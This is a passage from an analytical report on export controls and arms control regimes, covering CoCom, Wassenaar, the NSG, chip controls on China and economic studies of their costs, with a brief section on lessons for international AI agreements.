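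In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Wasil and colleagues, American officials thought a country could still hide banned work in facilities it did not have to declare, and they feared inspections would expose companies' confidential information. The civilian biotechnology industry made the ban harder to check, even though biological weapons had no commercial value. This supports Vaynman and Volpe's argument about information more than the argument about lost trade.

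Good inspections don't guarantee a treaty's success. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, covered missiles and warheads with no civilian use and let each side inspect the other's. Russia stopped allowing inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before.

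The NSG also loosened its rules for items on the trigger list in September 2008, when members agreed to allow sales of reactors and fuel to India's safeguarded civilian facilities. Members could not normally make such sales because India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards. The NSG attributed the decision to India's commitments, including separating its civilian facilities from its military ones, continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests and strengthening its export controls. But the United States had pressed for the exemption because it wanted India as a strategic partner, and reactor makers in several countries hoped for orders.

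The group decides by consensus and every member accepted the change, so no member was free riding. They decided that the old limit's drawbacks outweighed what it achieved against a country that already had nuclear weapons. But they did not open all nuclear trade to India. Under the group's later rules, countries buying enrichment and reprocessing technology must still belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has not joined.

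### Offering civilian technology in return for restraint

Civilian value can also help sustain a limit if countries have to accept the limit to get the benefits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires restraint from its members, and in return Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits others to help. The NSG's guidelines reinforce this exchange. They make safeguards a condition of most trigger-list sales, but also call for suppliers to facilitate access to nuclear material for peaceful uses. A country that wants nuclear power therefore has a reason to accept inspections, and that reason is stronger when the civilian industry is more valuable.

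Iran's response to losing a benefit shows the same incentive, though the benefit was mostly ordinary trade. In 2015 Iran agreed to limits on its nuclear programme and extensive monitoring in exchange for relief from economic sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Wasil and colleagues report that Iran at first continued to comply, as IAEA inspectors confirmed, but complied less as the sanctions intensified.

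Like the chemical convention's trade restrictions, such a bargain works only if its members control enough of the market. The buyer must also be able to benefit from civilian use without gaining the weapon, or at least without gaining it undetected. Iraq met the formal conditions and cheated. In 1994 the NSG added a rule that suppliers must be satisfied that a sale will not contribute to nuclear weapons, even if the buyer belongs to the treaty. But too much caution can undermine the offer. Countries outside the NSG have complained that its members deprive them of the benefits of nuclear technology through rules they had no part in making.

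### Wasil and colleagues' lessons for AI

Wasil and colleagues examined the IAEA, the START treaties, the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions and the Wassenaar Arrangement to draw lessons for international agreements on AI. Their main conclusion is that such agreements will need strong verification. They contrast the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which both send inspectors, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

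The cases Wasil and colleagues describe also show how much inspectors can miss or fail to stop. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The OPCW can launch a "challenge inspection" at short notice, which the accused country cannot refuse, but no government had requested one by the time Wasil and colleagues wrote. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, and Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the UN Security Council. If an AI inspectorate had to refer violations to the same council, a veto could block action even when inspectors had found the evidence.

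Wasil and colleagues expect governments to tolerate more intrusive checks if they think AI is more dangerous. They suggest on-site inspections, access to code and data centres, and hardware that automatically alerts an international authority to unauthorised activity. They also want technical experts inside any AI institution, because an agreement could quickly become outdated. They think that decisions by consensus can cause deadlock, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement. In their view, a bilateral agreement between the United States and China would avoid that problem but could collapse in a political crisis, as New START's inspections did.

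Another recommendation is to share the benefits of safe AI with countries that join, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy and the OPCW with chemistry. This could attract countries that lack advanced AI. The offer would be less persuasive to the United States or China, which can build the technology themselves and would give up some of its benefits by accepting a limit.

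## The Cold War embargo and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The closest precedent for today's chip controls is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies used it to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc for more than forty years, without a treaty. Unlike the nuclear, chemical and missile groups, CoCom existed to hold back a particular rival. It also covered ordinary industrial goods, such as computers, telephone equipment and machine tools.

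### How CoCom worked

In 1949 Britain and France, alarmed by Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb, began negotiating a list of goods that Western Europe would not sell to the East. Casey notes that American officials wanted the two countries to lead the talks because they thought this would make success more likely. By January 1950 nine countries had agreed on lists and set up a committee of experts in Paris. CoCom eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

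CoCom had no power to enforce its decisions, so each government put the agreed controls into its own law. Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, describes a staff of about twenty in an annex to the US embassy and weekly consultations among members. Members kept the committee secret until 1953, when the US government revealed it to answer complaints in Congress that the allies were not cooperating. They never published the lists of controlled goods. Secrecy made Soviet retaliation less likely and helped European governments take part in an embargo that might have been politically impossible to join openly.

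The committee kept three lists, for atomic energy, munitions and dual-use industrial goods, and every member had to agree before it could add or remove an item. According to Lipson, the industrial list caused the most disagreement. This supports the claim that dual-use limits are harder to sustain, because the same governments, facing the same enemy, argued more about machinery than about arms. But it isn't clear from this whether they were arguing about lost sales or about how dangerous the machinery was.

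A member that wanted to sell one of the most tightly controlled items had to ask for an exception. Exceptions also required unanimous consent, so each government could veto the others' sales. Partners of the United States noticed that it applied for exceptions more often than any other member and also used its veto the most.

At the meetings, each government also learned what the others were refusing to sell. A West European country could then judge whether its sacrifice was worthwhile, and had less reason to fear that a neighbour was secretly taking its customers. García-Alonso and Hartley's model suggests that this matters because governments that would all prefer restraint may still sell if they expect others to.

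### The embargo narrows

American officials often wanted to weaken the whole Soviet economy, while most of the European allies wanted to withhold only goods of military value. The wider embargo would have cost the Europeans much more. US exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million in 1947 to less than $10 million in 1952, but the United States depended so little on that trade that the loss mattered little. Western Europe needed to import $5–6 billion of goods from the East during its postwar recovery, according to an American estimate cited in Mastanduno (1988), *Trade as a strategic weapon*.

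European governments had strategic as well as commercial reasons for caution. Norway, Denmark and Belgium were exposed to a Soviet attack, and Germany had occupied them only a few years earlier. Mastanduno notes that they were especially wary of the strategic risks of economic warfare. Allies close to an enemy may worry more about provoking it than about its technical progress.

The Korean War, which began in 1950, persuaded the Europeans to accept a broad embargo, but only for a few years. In 1954, after British proposals for a shorter list, members cut the number of listed items from 474 to 252. The United States, which had been controlling another 113 items on its own, brought its list roughly into line with the shorter one. In a tacit exchange, the allies agreed to improve enforcement.

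Scholars disagree about whether the United States had to force its allies to cooperate. In 1951 Congress threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. Lipson reports that the political scientist Lisa Martin sees CoCom as a case of a dominant state preventing its allies from free riding. Mastanduno thinks the threat was never credible, because the United States valued Western Europe's recovery more than a tight embargo. He argues that the allies cooperated mainly because the Korean War had changed their own preferences, an account Lipson describes as widely accepted.

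According to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the narrower embargo worked reasonably well in the 1960s. Washington put alliance solidarity first, generally accepted the allies' wish for a short list, and negotiated for better enforcement. Agreement about what was dangerous seems to have done more to hold the coalition together than punishment did.

### Thousands of exceptions

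In the 1970s relations between the superpowers improved, and CoCom members asked for many more exceptions. An applicant had to show that an item had lost its military significance or was unlikely to have a military use. Exceptions reached the thousands each year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance. As Washington requested more exceptions, so did its allies, and some members began to ignore CoCom altogether.

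Most of this was probably disagreement about danger rather than free riding. Applicants asked openly, and any other member could refuse. During détente, many governments sincerely believed that trade with the Soviet Union was becoming safer. But a government that sought exceptions for its own companies while vetoing its allies' requests would look like a free rider, and the American record gave reason for this suspicion.

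Some American officials concluded that the embargo targeted the wrong things. In 1976 a Pentagon task force led by Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued for controlling the know-how to design and manufacture products more than the products themselves. It even favoured controls on computers for commercial use, because their spread would increase the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. The Pentagon then listed critical technologies in fifteen broad areas.

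The task force had a point, since a country that can make its own computers no longer needs to import them. Governments now control chipmaking machines as well as chips for the same reason. But manufacturing know-how is harder to link to a military or civilian customer than a finished product is, because it serves both. Controls on know-how therefore put more civilian trade at risk, and allies who had accepted a narrow embargo had less reason to support them.

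### The pipeline dispute

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States gave up on détente, but West European governments went ahead with plans for a pipeline to bring them Soviet gas. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union. In 1982 it extended them to European companies supplying the pipeline. It claimed authority over foreign goods that contained American technology, as it does today under the foreign direct product rule.

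The allies were furious. British prime minister Margaret Thatcher complained of layoffs in an already struggling economy, and the French foreign minister warned that the policy might be the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance. European governments told their companies to ignore the American embargo and honour their contracts. Lind and Mastanduno report that the sanctions hardly affected the Soviet Union.

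European governments had not agreed to withhold the equipment, and they defied Washington openly. They wanted the pipeline built, partly because they thought trade would improve relations with the East, so they were not free riders hoping for an embargo that bound everyone else. They also objected to using export controls to punish Soviet behaviour, a purpose they had not accepted in CoCom.

### Milling machines for submarines

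In 1987 American intelligence analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had quieter, more sophisticated propellers than any the Soviet Union had made before, which made the submarines much harder for NATO to track. Investigators found that Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg Våpenfabrik had violated CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets advanced computer-controlled milling machines. A shipyard in Leningrad had used the machines to make the propellers.

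Toshiba had previously refused to sell such machines, but Lind and Mastanduno report that it reconsidered after learning that French firms were breaking the rules by selling similar equipment. This closely resembles the weakest-link problem in Hirshleifer's theory. Once one supplier sold the machines, Toshiba could reason that refusing would lose it a customer without protecting anyone.

The French and Japanese cases are the clearest examples of free riding in CoCom's history. The governments had agreed to the limit, but companies profited by breaking it, and the military harm fell on the whole alliance. Even here, there was some disagreement about the danger. The French government defended its companies' sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits, that détente had been "in vogue" at the time, and that CoCom "did not work very well". The first two excuses are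 reasons to doubt that the sales were dangerous, and only the third is about other suppliers' lack of restraint.

Kongsberg's part in the affair also shows how far a company's incentives can diverge from its country's. Norway bordered the Soviet Union and relied on NATO for its defence, so it had an obvious interest in tracking Soviet submarines, yet Kongsberg, which the state owned, helped make them quieter.

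### Did the embargo slow the Soviet Union?

Soviet agents obtained a lot of Western technology without help from any CoCom government. In 1963 the KGB set up a directorate for this purpose, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents worldwide were trying to steal foreign technology. They bribed customs officials, infiltrated companies and set up dummy firms. In 1982 the deputy director of the CIA said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Much of the leakage was therefore a problem of detection, because even allies that fully supported the embargo could not always tell where a shipment would end up.

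Using documents from a defector, the US Defense Department calculated that these acquisitions had greatly reduced America's lead in microelectronics. It put the lead at 10–12 years in the mid-1970s and 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The department favoured stricter controls, so it had some reason to emphasise the damage.

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union fell behind less because of CoCom than because its economy could not make good use of the technology it acquired. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western factory, the West had moved on. Adopting a new process could make managers miss their production quotas. Factories in different industries had few direct links, so it was hard to find suppliers for new equipment. Managers of one plant made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and turning the valve three times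 counterclockwise.

Other evidence suggests that the embargo helped. Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology imports Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. In 1978 Maurice Mountain estimated that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years, but he was judging a policy he had helped to run, having directed the Pentagon's export-control work. The CIA soon reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

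The microelectronics figures are hard to reconcile with the argument that the Soviets couldn't absorb technology. If acquisitions cut the American lead by about six years, Soviet engineers must have made good use of some of them, and stopping more of them would have been valuable. Lind and Mastanduno partly account for this by noting that the Soviet military had priority for money, equipment and scientists and was reasonably capable of innovation, while the civilian economy was much weaker.

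The embargo and the Soviet economy's weaknesses may also have reinforced each other. A company that buys a machine legally can get training, spare parts and repairs from the manufacturer, but a smuggler usually can't. A country whose own suppliers are poor would miss this help the most. CoCom probably delayed Soviet progress by some years without preventing it, but the length of the delay is uncertain.

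### Lind and Mastanduno's warning about China

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom: lists of controlled goods grow, enforcement weakens, and partners quarrel. They expect all three problems to be worse with China.

One account gives three reasons why export control lists grow. Military and civilian industries overlap, so officials can always find another useful item to restrict. Presidents also use these controls to respond to unrelated events, as Jimmy Carter did after the Soviet Union put the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky on trial. And politicians win attention by accusing officials of being too lenient. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that, as *The Economist* pointed out, anyone could buy at a thousand places.

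The Biden administration promised strict controls on a small set of technologies, which it described as a "small yard" with a "high fence". One of its former officials told Lind and Mastanduno that keeping the yard small was a daily battle. American chip controls have kept growing since they wrote. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* extended them to some overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

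CoCom's history supports the first lesson less well. Its members nearly halved the list in 1954, and Casey finds that later expansions were infrequent. American demands grew more consistently than the agreed list. Members' discipline declined most visibly in the 1970s, when governments were relaxing the embargo. Reduced fear of the Soviet Union explains the decline better than an overlong list does.

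The lesson about quarrels has stronger support, especially from the pipeline dispute. Lind and Mastanduno add that controls on foreign products give foreign companies a reason to stop using American parts. They blame such controls for a fall in American firms' share of the world satellite market, from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, although other changes in the industry may have contributed.

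Their comparison of the two rivals is the most persuasive part of the argument.

| | Soviet bloc | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the key technology | Mostly the United States and its allies | Mostly the United States and its allies |
| How the allies see the threat | Close and constant, though views varied | Strong in Japan, less direct in Germany and the Netherlands; South Korea and Taiwan also fear provoking China |
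| Importance as a trading partner | At most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade | The largest partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| How suppliers coordinate | Regular meetings and decisions that applied to all members at once | Separate talks between Washington and each government |
| Ability to absorb technology | Poor, especially in civilian industry | Strong |

China's importance as a customer makes it more tempting for governments to free ride on others' export limits, and a government that feels less threatened by China may have no interest in the limits at all. CoCom's members quarrelled even though they had fairly little trade to lose and belonged to military alliances against the countries they embargoed.

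China's industrial record is also very different from the Soviet Union's, because Chinese firms learned from foreign companies and then overtook many of them. Lind and Mastanduno report that China accounts for 80 percent of world solar cell exports and supplies 80 percent of lithium-ion batteries. Leaked machines may therefore help China more than they helped the Soviet Union. But success in solar panels does not guarantee success in lithography, where a few companies have built up know-how over decades.

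Some former officials and analysts want a new version of CoCom, but Lind and Mastanduno advise against it. They think a formal body would force allies to choose between Washington and Beijing, and that a country such as South Korea might refuse to join. The United States might then feel compelled to sanction that country. But they also complain that the present arrangement has no common rules and that its delays let Chinese firms stockpile equipment before allied controls take effect. CoCom's founders avoided a public choice by keeping the committee secret. Secrecy would be much harder now that Washington publishes the names of the Chinese companies it restricts.

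Casey, Lipson, and Lind and Mastanduno all rely heavily on Mastanduno's 1992 history of CoCom, so their agreement on a point does not count as several independent confirmations.

### Why the allies replaced CoCom

CoCom ended because its members no longer wanted it, not because of free riding. They decided in November 1993 to close it, and did so on 31 March 1994. According to Lipson, they did this because they had become more concerned about their industries' competitiveness, thought the controls were holding back market reforms in former communist countries, and felt that the United States dominated the committee. The US government itself believed that the embargo was making it harder for Russia to convert arms factories to civilian production.

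The allies still wanted some coordination, largely because of what the 1991 Gulf War had revealed about Iraq's weapons programmes. They spent more than two years negotiating a successor. The hardest question was whether to include Russia, which had contracts to sell Iran submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. In December 1994 the United States proposed going ahead without Russia. Japan and the European governments cared less about the Iranian sales and thought a group without such a large supplier would be ineffective. In June 1995 the United States agreed to include Russia.

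This was another disagreement about danger, and it concerned conventional weapons. A large civilian market is not the only thing that divides suppliers.

Thirty-three countries founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in July 1996. It now has 42 members and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Like CoCom, it is informal and keeps agreed lists of controlled items, but it lacks three things that made CoCom stricter.

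The Wassenaar Arrangement has no named target, and its founding text rules out targeting any country or bloc or obstructing genuine civilian trade. Members informally agreed to be wary of Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, but France and Germany resisted naming proscribed countries.

Members also have no veto over one another's sales. If one government refuses to export a dual-use item, another may still approve essentially the same sale, and only has to notify the first government within 60 days of granting the licence. By then the sale may be impossible to stop. Notices of refusals could even encourage other members to make the sale, because they identify a customer still looking for a supplier. Lipson cites a report that Russia nearly wrecked the negotiations by insisting on using other countries' refusals as sales leads.

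The third weakness is that Russia belongs to the group. CoCom's members disagreed about how to restrain the Soviet Union, but they were all allied against it. Wassenaar's members include countries that now regard each other as military threats. A single member can block an addition to the control list, as in CoCom, but cannot veto another member's sale, as a CoCom member could.

Lipson also found that the members disagreed about the problem they were solving. The United States thought governments would be tempted to cheat, so it wanted monitoring and enforcement. The Europeans thought the main difficulty was mismatched national policies, and that penalties would be counterproductive. A loose forum would invite free riding if the Americans were right, but if the Europeans were right, governments mostly needed a place to agree on common rules. CoCom's record gives each side some support, since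 the milling-machine sales involved cheating and the pipeline dispute did not.

Lipson favoured a broad membership, hoping that working together would gradually teach officials from former target countries to value export controls. Russia's later behaviour has not fulfilled this hope. Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia has obstructed updates to the lists, continued to sell sensitive items to unstable places, and used the information members share to gather intelligence.

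### Listing chips without Russia

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Wassenaar's members have failed to agree on several major additions to the lists. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI reports that Russia has been vetoing new items there and in the nuclear and missile groups. Russia has no interest in controls meant partly to weaken its own armed forces, so blocking them is not free riding. The other members can't expel Russia. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* points out that Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure and that creating one would need Russia's consent.

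Other members have responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. In 2024 France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, Norway and several others introduced or expanded national controls on emerging technologies, in many cases including quantum computers and advanced semiconductors. That September the United States added controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and other items, and created a licence exception for countries with equivalent rules. CSIS counted eleven countries that had adopted or announced such rules and were eligible for the exception for at least some of the 24 technologies covered.

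The licence exception is a selective incentive of the kind Olson described, because it gives easier access to American technology only to countries that adopt the controls. Other countries must keep applying for licences.

Wassenaar is still useful for preparing these national rules. SIPRI notes that members discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing there before adopting them at home. This suggests that Russia's veto has made it harder for Wassenaar to make decisions as a group, but has done less to stop members from agreeing among themselves. In March 2025, however, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings, so Russia is not the only obstacle.

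Separate national lists also create a new opportunity for free riding, especially within the European Union. Goods move freely between its member states, so a company could buy a machine in a country that controls it and export it from one that doesn't. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that the European Commission warned of this "forum shopping" and of an incoherent patchwork of rules. More than half of the EU's members had added national controls to the common list.

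European industry disliked the patchwork too. CSIS reports that VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 engineering companies, urged Wassenaar's members to implement the controls they had discussed even if Russia vetoed them. This suggests that some exporters will accept limits on their sales if their competitors face the same limits.

In September 2025 the Commission added the blocked items to the list that binds all 27 member states. They included quantum computers, advanced computing chips and equipment for making and testing semiconductors. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, EU governments had endorsed these items even though the international groups could not agree on them unanimously. The new list took effect in November 2025.

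Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on which items need an export licence, but each government decides for itself whether to grant one to a particular customer. CSIS reports that European allies are wary of a new group that would explicitly target China, because they fear for their trade and investment there. Under Wassenaar, they can list a chipmaking machine without saying that China's purchase of it would be dangerous, which postpones the argument until a company applies to sell one there.

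China could eventually take part in decisions about the list. It applied to join Wassenaar in the 2000s, but members' doubts about its export record stalled the application, and China lost interest. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) discusses a possible new bid and quotes a diplomatic source who expected members such as Russia, the United States, South Korea and Japan to differ on it. SIPRI suggests reviewing the old application to bring China's controls closer to international standards. All 42 members would have to agree to admit China, which could then veto new controls on chips, as Russia can.

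## Trade and company data on who bears the cost

Governments decide which chips and machines need an export licence, but companies lose the sales. Economists have begun to measure these losses with customs records, share prices and data on which companies supply which. The same data help them study whether civilian demand makes a good costlier to restrict, and whether other suppliers replace the restricted exports.

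### The best tax on a dual-use export

Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, ask how heavily a government should tax an export that a rival's military might use. In their model, each country values its citizens' consumption and its military strength relative to the rival's. An export tax makes the good more expensive for the rival's military, but it also raises prices for the exporting country's own buyers, because some of the good returns inside imported products.

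They measure the two effects by following the good through the supply chain and adjusting for taxes along the way:

- Military centrality is the share of the good's sales that ends up with the rival's armed forces, either directly or inside other products.
- Distortion centrality is the share that returns to the exporting country inside imports.

Their illustration is an American chip sold to China. Of each dollar of sales, roughly 20 cents goes to the Chinese military and 10 cents returns to the United States in electronics. If we leave out import tariffs and the extra profit a country can make by taxing a good that few others sell, the best tax is:

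Tax as a share of the buyer's price = (w × military centrality − distortion centrality) / σ

Here w is the weight the government puts on weakening the rival's forces, relative to consumption at home, and σ measures how readily the buyer switches to other suppliers. Suppose w is 3 and σ is 2. The tax is then (3 × 0.20 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.25, or a quarter of the price the buyer pays. If σ is 5 instead, the tax falls to a tenth of the price. If w is one half or less, the government has no security reason to tax the chip.

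Civilian demand lowers the best tax because it reduces the military share. If only 5 cents of each dollar reached the Chinese military, the tax in the first example would be 2.5 percent of the price instead of 25 percent. A government that weighs security and consumption in this way will restrict a mostly civilian good less than a mostly military one. This is a reason to expect looser limits on chips than on missiles, but looser limits aren't necessarily harder to sustain.

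Governments usually either ban an export or allow it. Alekseev and Lin treat a ban as a second-best choice for a government that can't fine-tune a tax, and think it makes sense only if the best tax would be high. Their simple model also assumes that workers who lose export orders move straight into other work at the same wage, so it probably understates what a control costs the exporting country.

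### Controls follow the security climate

The weight w should rise when governments feel threatened, and Alekseev and Lin find signs of this in rules and trade. Between 2007 and 2023, the goods that EU customs authorities flag as dual-use grew from 25 to 45 percent of world trade by value. The biggest jumps came in 2015 and 2022, after Russia's two attacks on Ukraine. These percentages greatly overstate the military content of trade, because one customs code can cover many products and most of them go to civilians. The 2022 additions, for example, included refrigerators and air conditioners.

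Alekseev and Lin scored goods by "military use". They took the share of each American industry's output that ends up with the US Defense Department and divided it by how easily buyers can switch between foreign suppliers. In 2018–19, governments worldwide placed half as many new export restrictions on the highest-scoring goods as on the lowest-scoring ones, but by 2022–23 they were placing twice as many on the highest-scoring goods.

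In 1990, countries in the same Cold War bloc traded more dual-use goods with each other than their other trade would predict. Alekseev and Lin put this advantage at a 40 percent "subsidy equivalent". It had disappeared by 2019. Among today's blocs, the war in Ukraine has reversed about half of the decline in this advantage since 1995. Countries at war since 1960 have also bought more from their friends and less from their enemies, and these changes have been larger for dual-use goods than for other imports.

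After 2022, the average military-use score of goods on the EU list fell slightly. Britain's wartime bans spread in a similar way, from weapons to the leather and machines used to produce them. As governments become more worried, they restrict more civilian trade, and each extra restriction costs more relative to the military supplies it cuts off.

The scores are of little use for judging particular chips, because Alekseev and Lin assign each product the military share of the whole industry that makes it. As a result, cruise ships rank fifth for military use, just behind tanks, and an AI chip scores no higher than the chip in a washing machine.

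### What happened to American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American companies whose Chinese customers were put on a US export-control list. American firms generally need a licence to sell controlled goods to companies on the strictest of these lists. Because Washington listed customers at different times, the researchers could compare each affected supplier with American companies that had no listed customer at the time. The comparison companies were of similar size, in the same industry, and also exported to China.

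In a sample of 250 listings between 2010 and 2022, which affected 156 suppliers, a supplier's shares fell about 2.5 percent over the twenty days after a listing, relative to what wider market movements would predict. The average loss was $857 million per company, or about $130 billion in all.

The study tracked the accounts of 655 exporters to China, 126 of them affected, from three years before a listing to three years after. Affected suppliers' revenue fell 8.6 percent and their employment fell 6.6 percent relative to the comparison companies. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. Investment didn't change significantly, which suggests that companies responded to the loss by cutting jobs but kept their long-term plans. Banks cut their term loans to these companies and charged them higher interest rates.

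Suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that the US government had not listed. They ended 50–75 percent more of these relationships than the comparison companies did, and they formed 60–68 percent fewer new relationships with Chinese firms. They may have feared that an unlisted customer would pass the goods to a listed one, or would soon be listed itself. So a control can reduce civilian trade by more than the rule requires.

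Within three years, the affected suppliers had gained no significant number of new customers in the United States, allied Asian countries or the European Union to replace those they had lost. They may have sold more to their existing customers, which these counts of relationships would not capture, but their revenue still fell, so any such sales did not make up the loss.

I would not read too much into the $130 billion.

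A supplier's share price reflects investors' guesses about future profits, including their fears of further controls. The accounting results leave out 17 of the 156 cases, those in which the first listing had little effect on the supplier's share price. Crosignani and colleagues report that including them gives similar but noisier results. Most of the listings came before October 2022, and the listed customers were in telecoms and transport as well as chips, so the study provides little evidence about the toolmakers during the AI boom.

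Investors and other exporters also bear some of the cost. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, found that mutual funds holding the affected shares had lower and more volatile returns, and that their managers responded by selling shares in exporters to China.

### Toolmakers' sales to China

The toolmakers' Chinese sales rose after the October 2022 controls, which seems to contradict the New York Fed study. According to figures the House Select Committee on the CCP obtained from the five largest companies, China spent $38 billion with them in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. The table gives China's share of each company's 2024 revenue, as reported by TrendForce. The combined figure for 2022 is calculated from the committee's finding that China's share rose by 56 percent in two years.

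| Toolmaker | Home country | China's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | 44% |
| Lam Research | United States | 42% |
| KLA | United States | 41% |
| ASML | Netherlands | 36% |
| Applied Materials | United States | 36% |
| All five, 2024 | | 39% |
| All five, 2022 | | about 25% |

The two findings are compatible because Crosignani and colleagues estimated how much affected companies lost compared with similar ones, while the committee added up sales. American toolmakers could have sold more to China than before and still have sold less than they would have without the controls.

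China's share also rose because business elsewhere was weak. The committee's figures imply that the five companies' revenue outside China fell from roughly $69 billion in 2022 to $59 billion in 2024, though exchange rates may explain part of the fall. If a government had cut off sales to China in 2024, its toolmakers would have struggled to replace the lost revenue elsewhere.

By late 2026 the market had changed greatly. Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) reports that ASML's third-quarter revenue was €11.66 billion, up 55 percent from a year earlier, and that the company's managers expected demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028. When a company can't fill all its orders, refusing a Chinese order may cost it little, as long as another customer wants the same kind of machine. In the worked example, the profit c would then be only the difference between what the Chinese buyer and the next buyer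 would pay.

Executives made a similar point before the boom. The committee quotes ASML's former chief executive Peter Wennink, who said that if China were excluded, "the fabs would be built somewhere else", perhaps with a temporary disruption. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, also expected customers to move their investment. Both had reason to reassure investors, just as toolmakers have reason to stress their losses when they lobby against controls.

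### Backfilling or stockpiling?

If foreign firms were backfilling, they would gain sales of the kinds of machine that American firms can no longer sell, and keep those sales for as long as the controls last. If Chinese buyers were stockpiling, they would order early from every supplier they expected to lose, including American ones, and then buy less.

Crosignani and colleagues provide the broadest evidence of backfilling. After Washington listed a Chinese company, its existing suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue than similar firms. The effect was stronger for suppliers in countries allied with the United States, whose products are probably closer substitutes for American ones. Their profits rose too, but not by a statistically significant amount. But the study measured each supplier's total revenue, so it can't show that the extra money came from the listed customer.

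ASML is a poor example of a foreign firm taking sales from American firms, though Crosignani and colleagues use it as one, because no American toolmaker sells competing lithography machines. ASML's machines did help Chinese factories expand, which weakened the American controls in a different way.

Tokyo Electron is more likely to have picked up sales that American firms lost, because it competes with Lam and Applied Materials in etching and deposition. Of the five companies, it got the largest share of its 2024 sales from China, but Lam and KLA were close behind. Some switching might not show up in total sales, if American firms sold to unrestricted factories while Tokyo Electron supplied the restricted ones. That would fit the committee's finding that non-American sales to restricted companies rose.

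American firms sometimes made up for sales lost to restrictions by selling to other Chinese companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP thinks Lam may have moved some sales in 2023 and 2024 from restricted companies to newer ones that took their place, and that Washington may not have restricted the newer companies until December 2024. No foreign supplier needed to replace Lam in those sales.

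Maintenance gives Dutch and Japanese firms another advantage. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service machines in advanced Chinese factories, while American toolmakers can't. A factory choosing between two etching machines has good reason to prefer the one whose maker can repair it.

There is also evidence of stockpiling. China's share of ASML's sales jumped from 27 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 42 percent in the third, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, spoke of "a very high cycle in China" over the previous couple of years and expected more normal business in 2026, though ASML (2025) did not expect its total sales to fall that year. A surge followed by a decline fits stockpiling better than backfilling. But lithography machines are so expensive that a few deliveries can swing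 a quarter's figures, and Chinese chipmakers were also building capacity to make older kinds of chip.

Backfilling probably explains some of the sales of etching and deposition machines, but not most of the growth in Chinese purchases, since American firms' revenue from China also grew. Stockpiling makes controls look cheaper than they are, because companies book extra sales while customers fear a new rule and the losses come later.

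### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Chinese toolmakers can also replace the restricted supply, and no agreement among the present suppliers can prevent it. ASML's executives have warned that controls encourage China to develop its own machines. Tighter controls would reduce ASML's sales, so the executives have an interest in making this argument, but other evidence supports it.

Crosignani and colleagues found that when Washington put a Chinese company on its export control list, the company cut ties with American suppliers and formed new ones with Chinese suppliers. Its total number of suppliers did not change significantly. They also cite research showing that US controls prompted more innovation in China. A new toolmaker needs factories willing to try its unproven machines, and factories have more reason to try them when they can no longer count on getting foreign machines.

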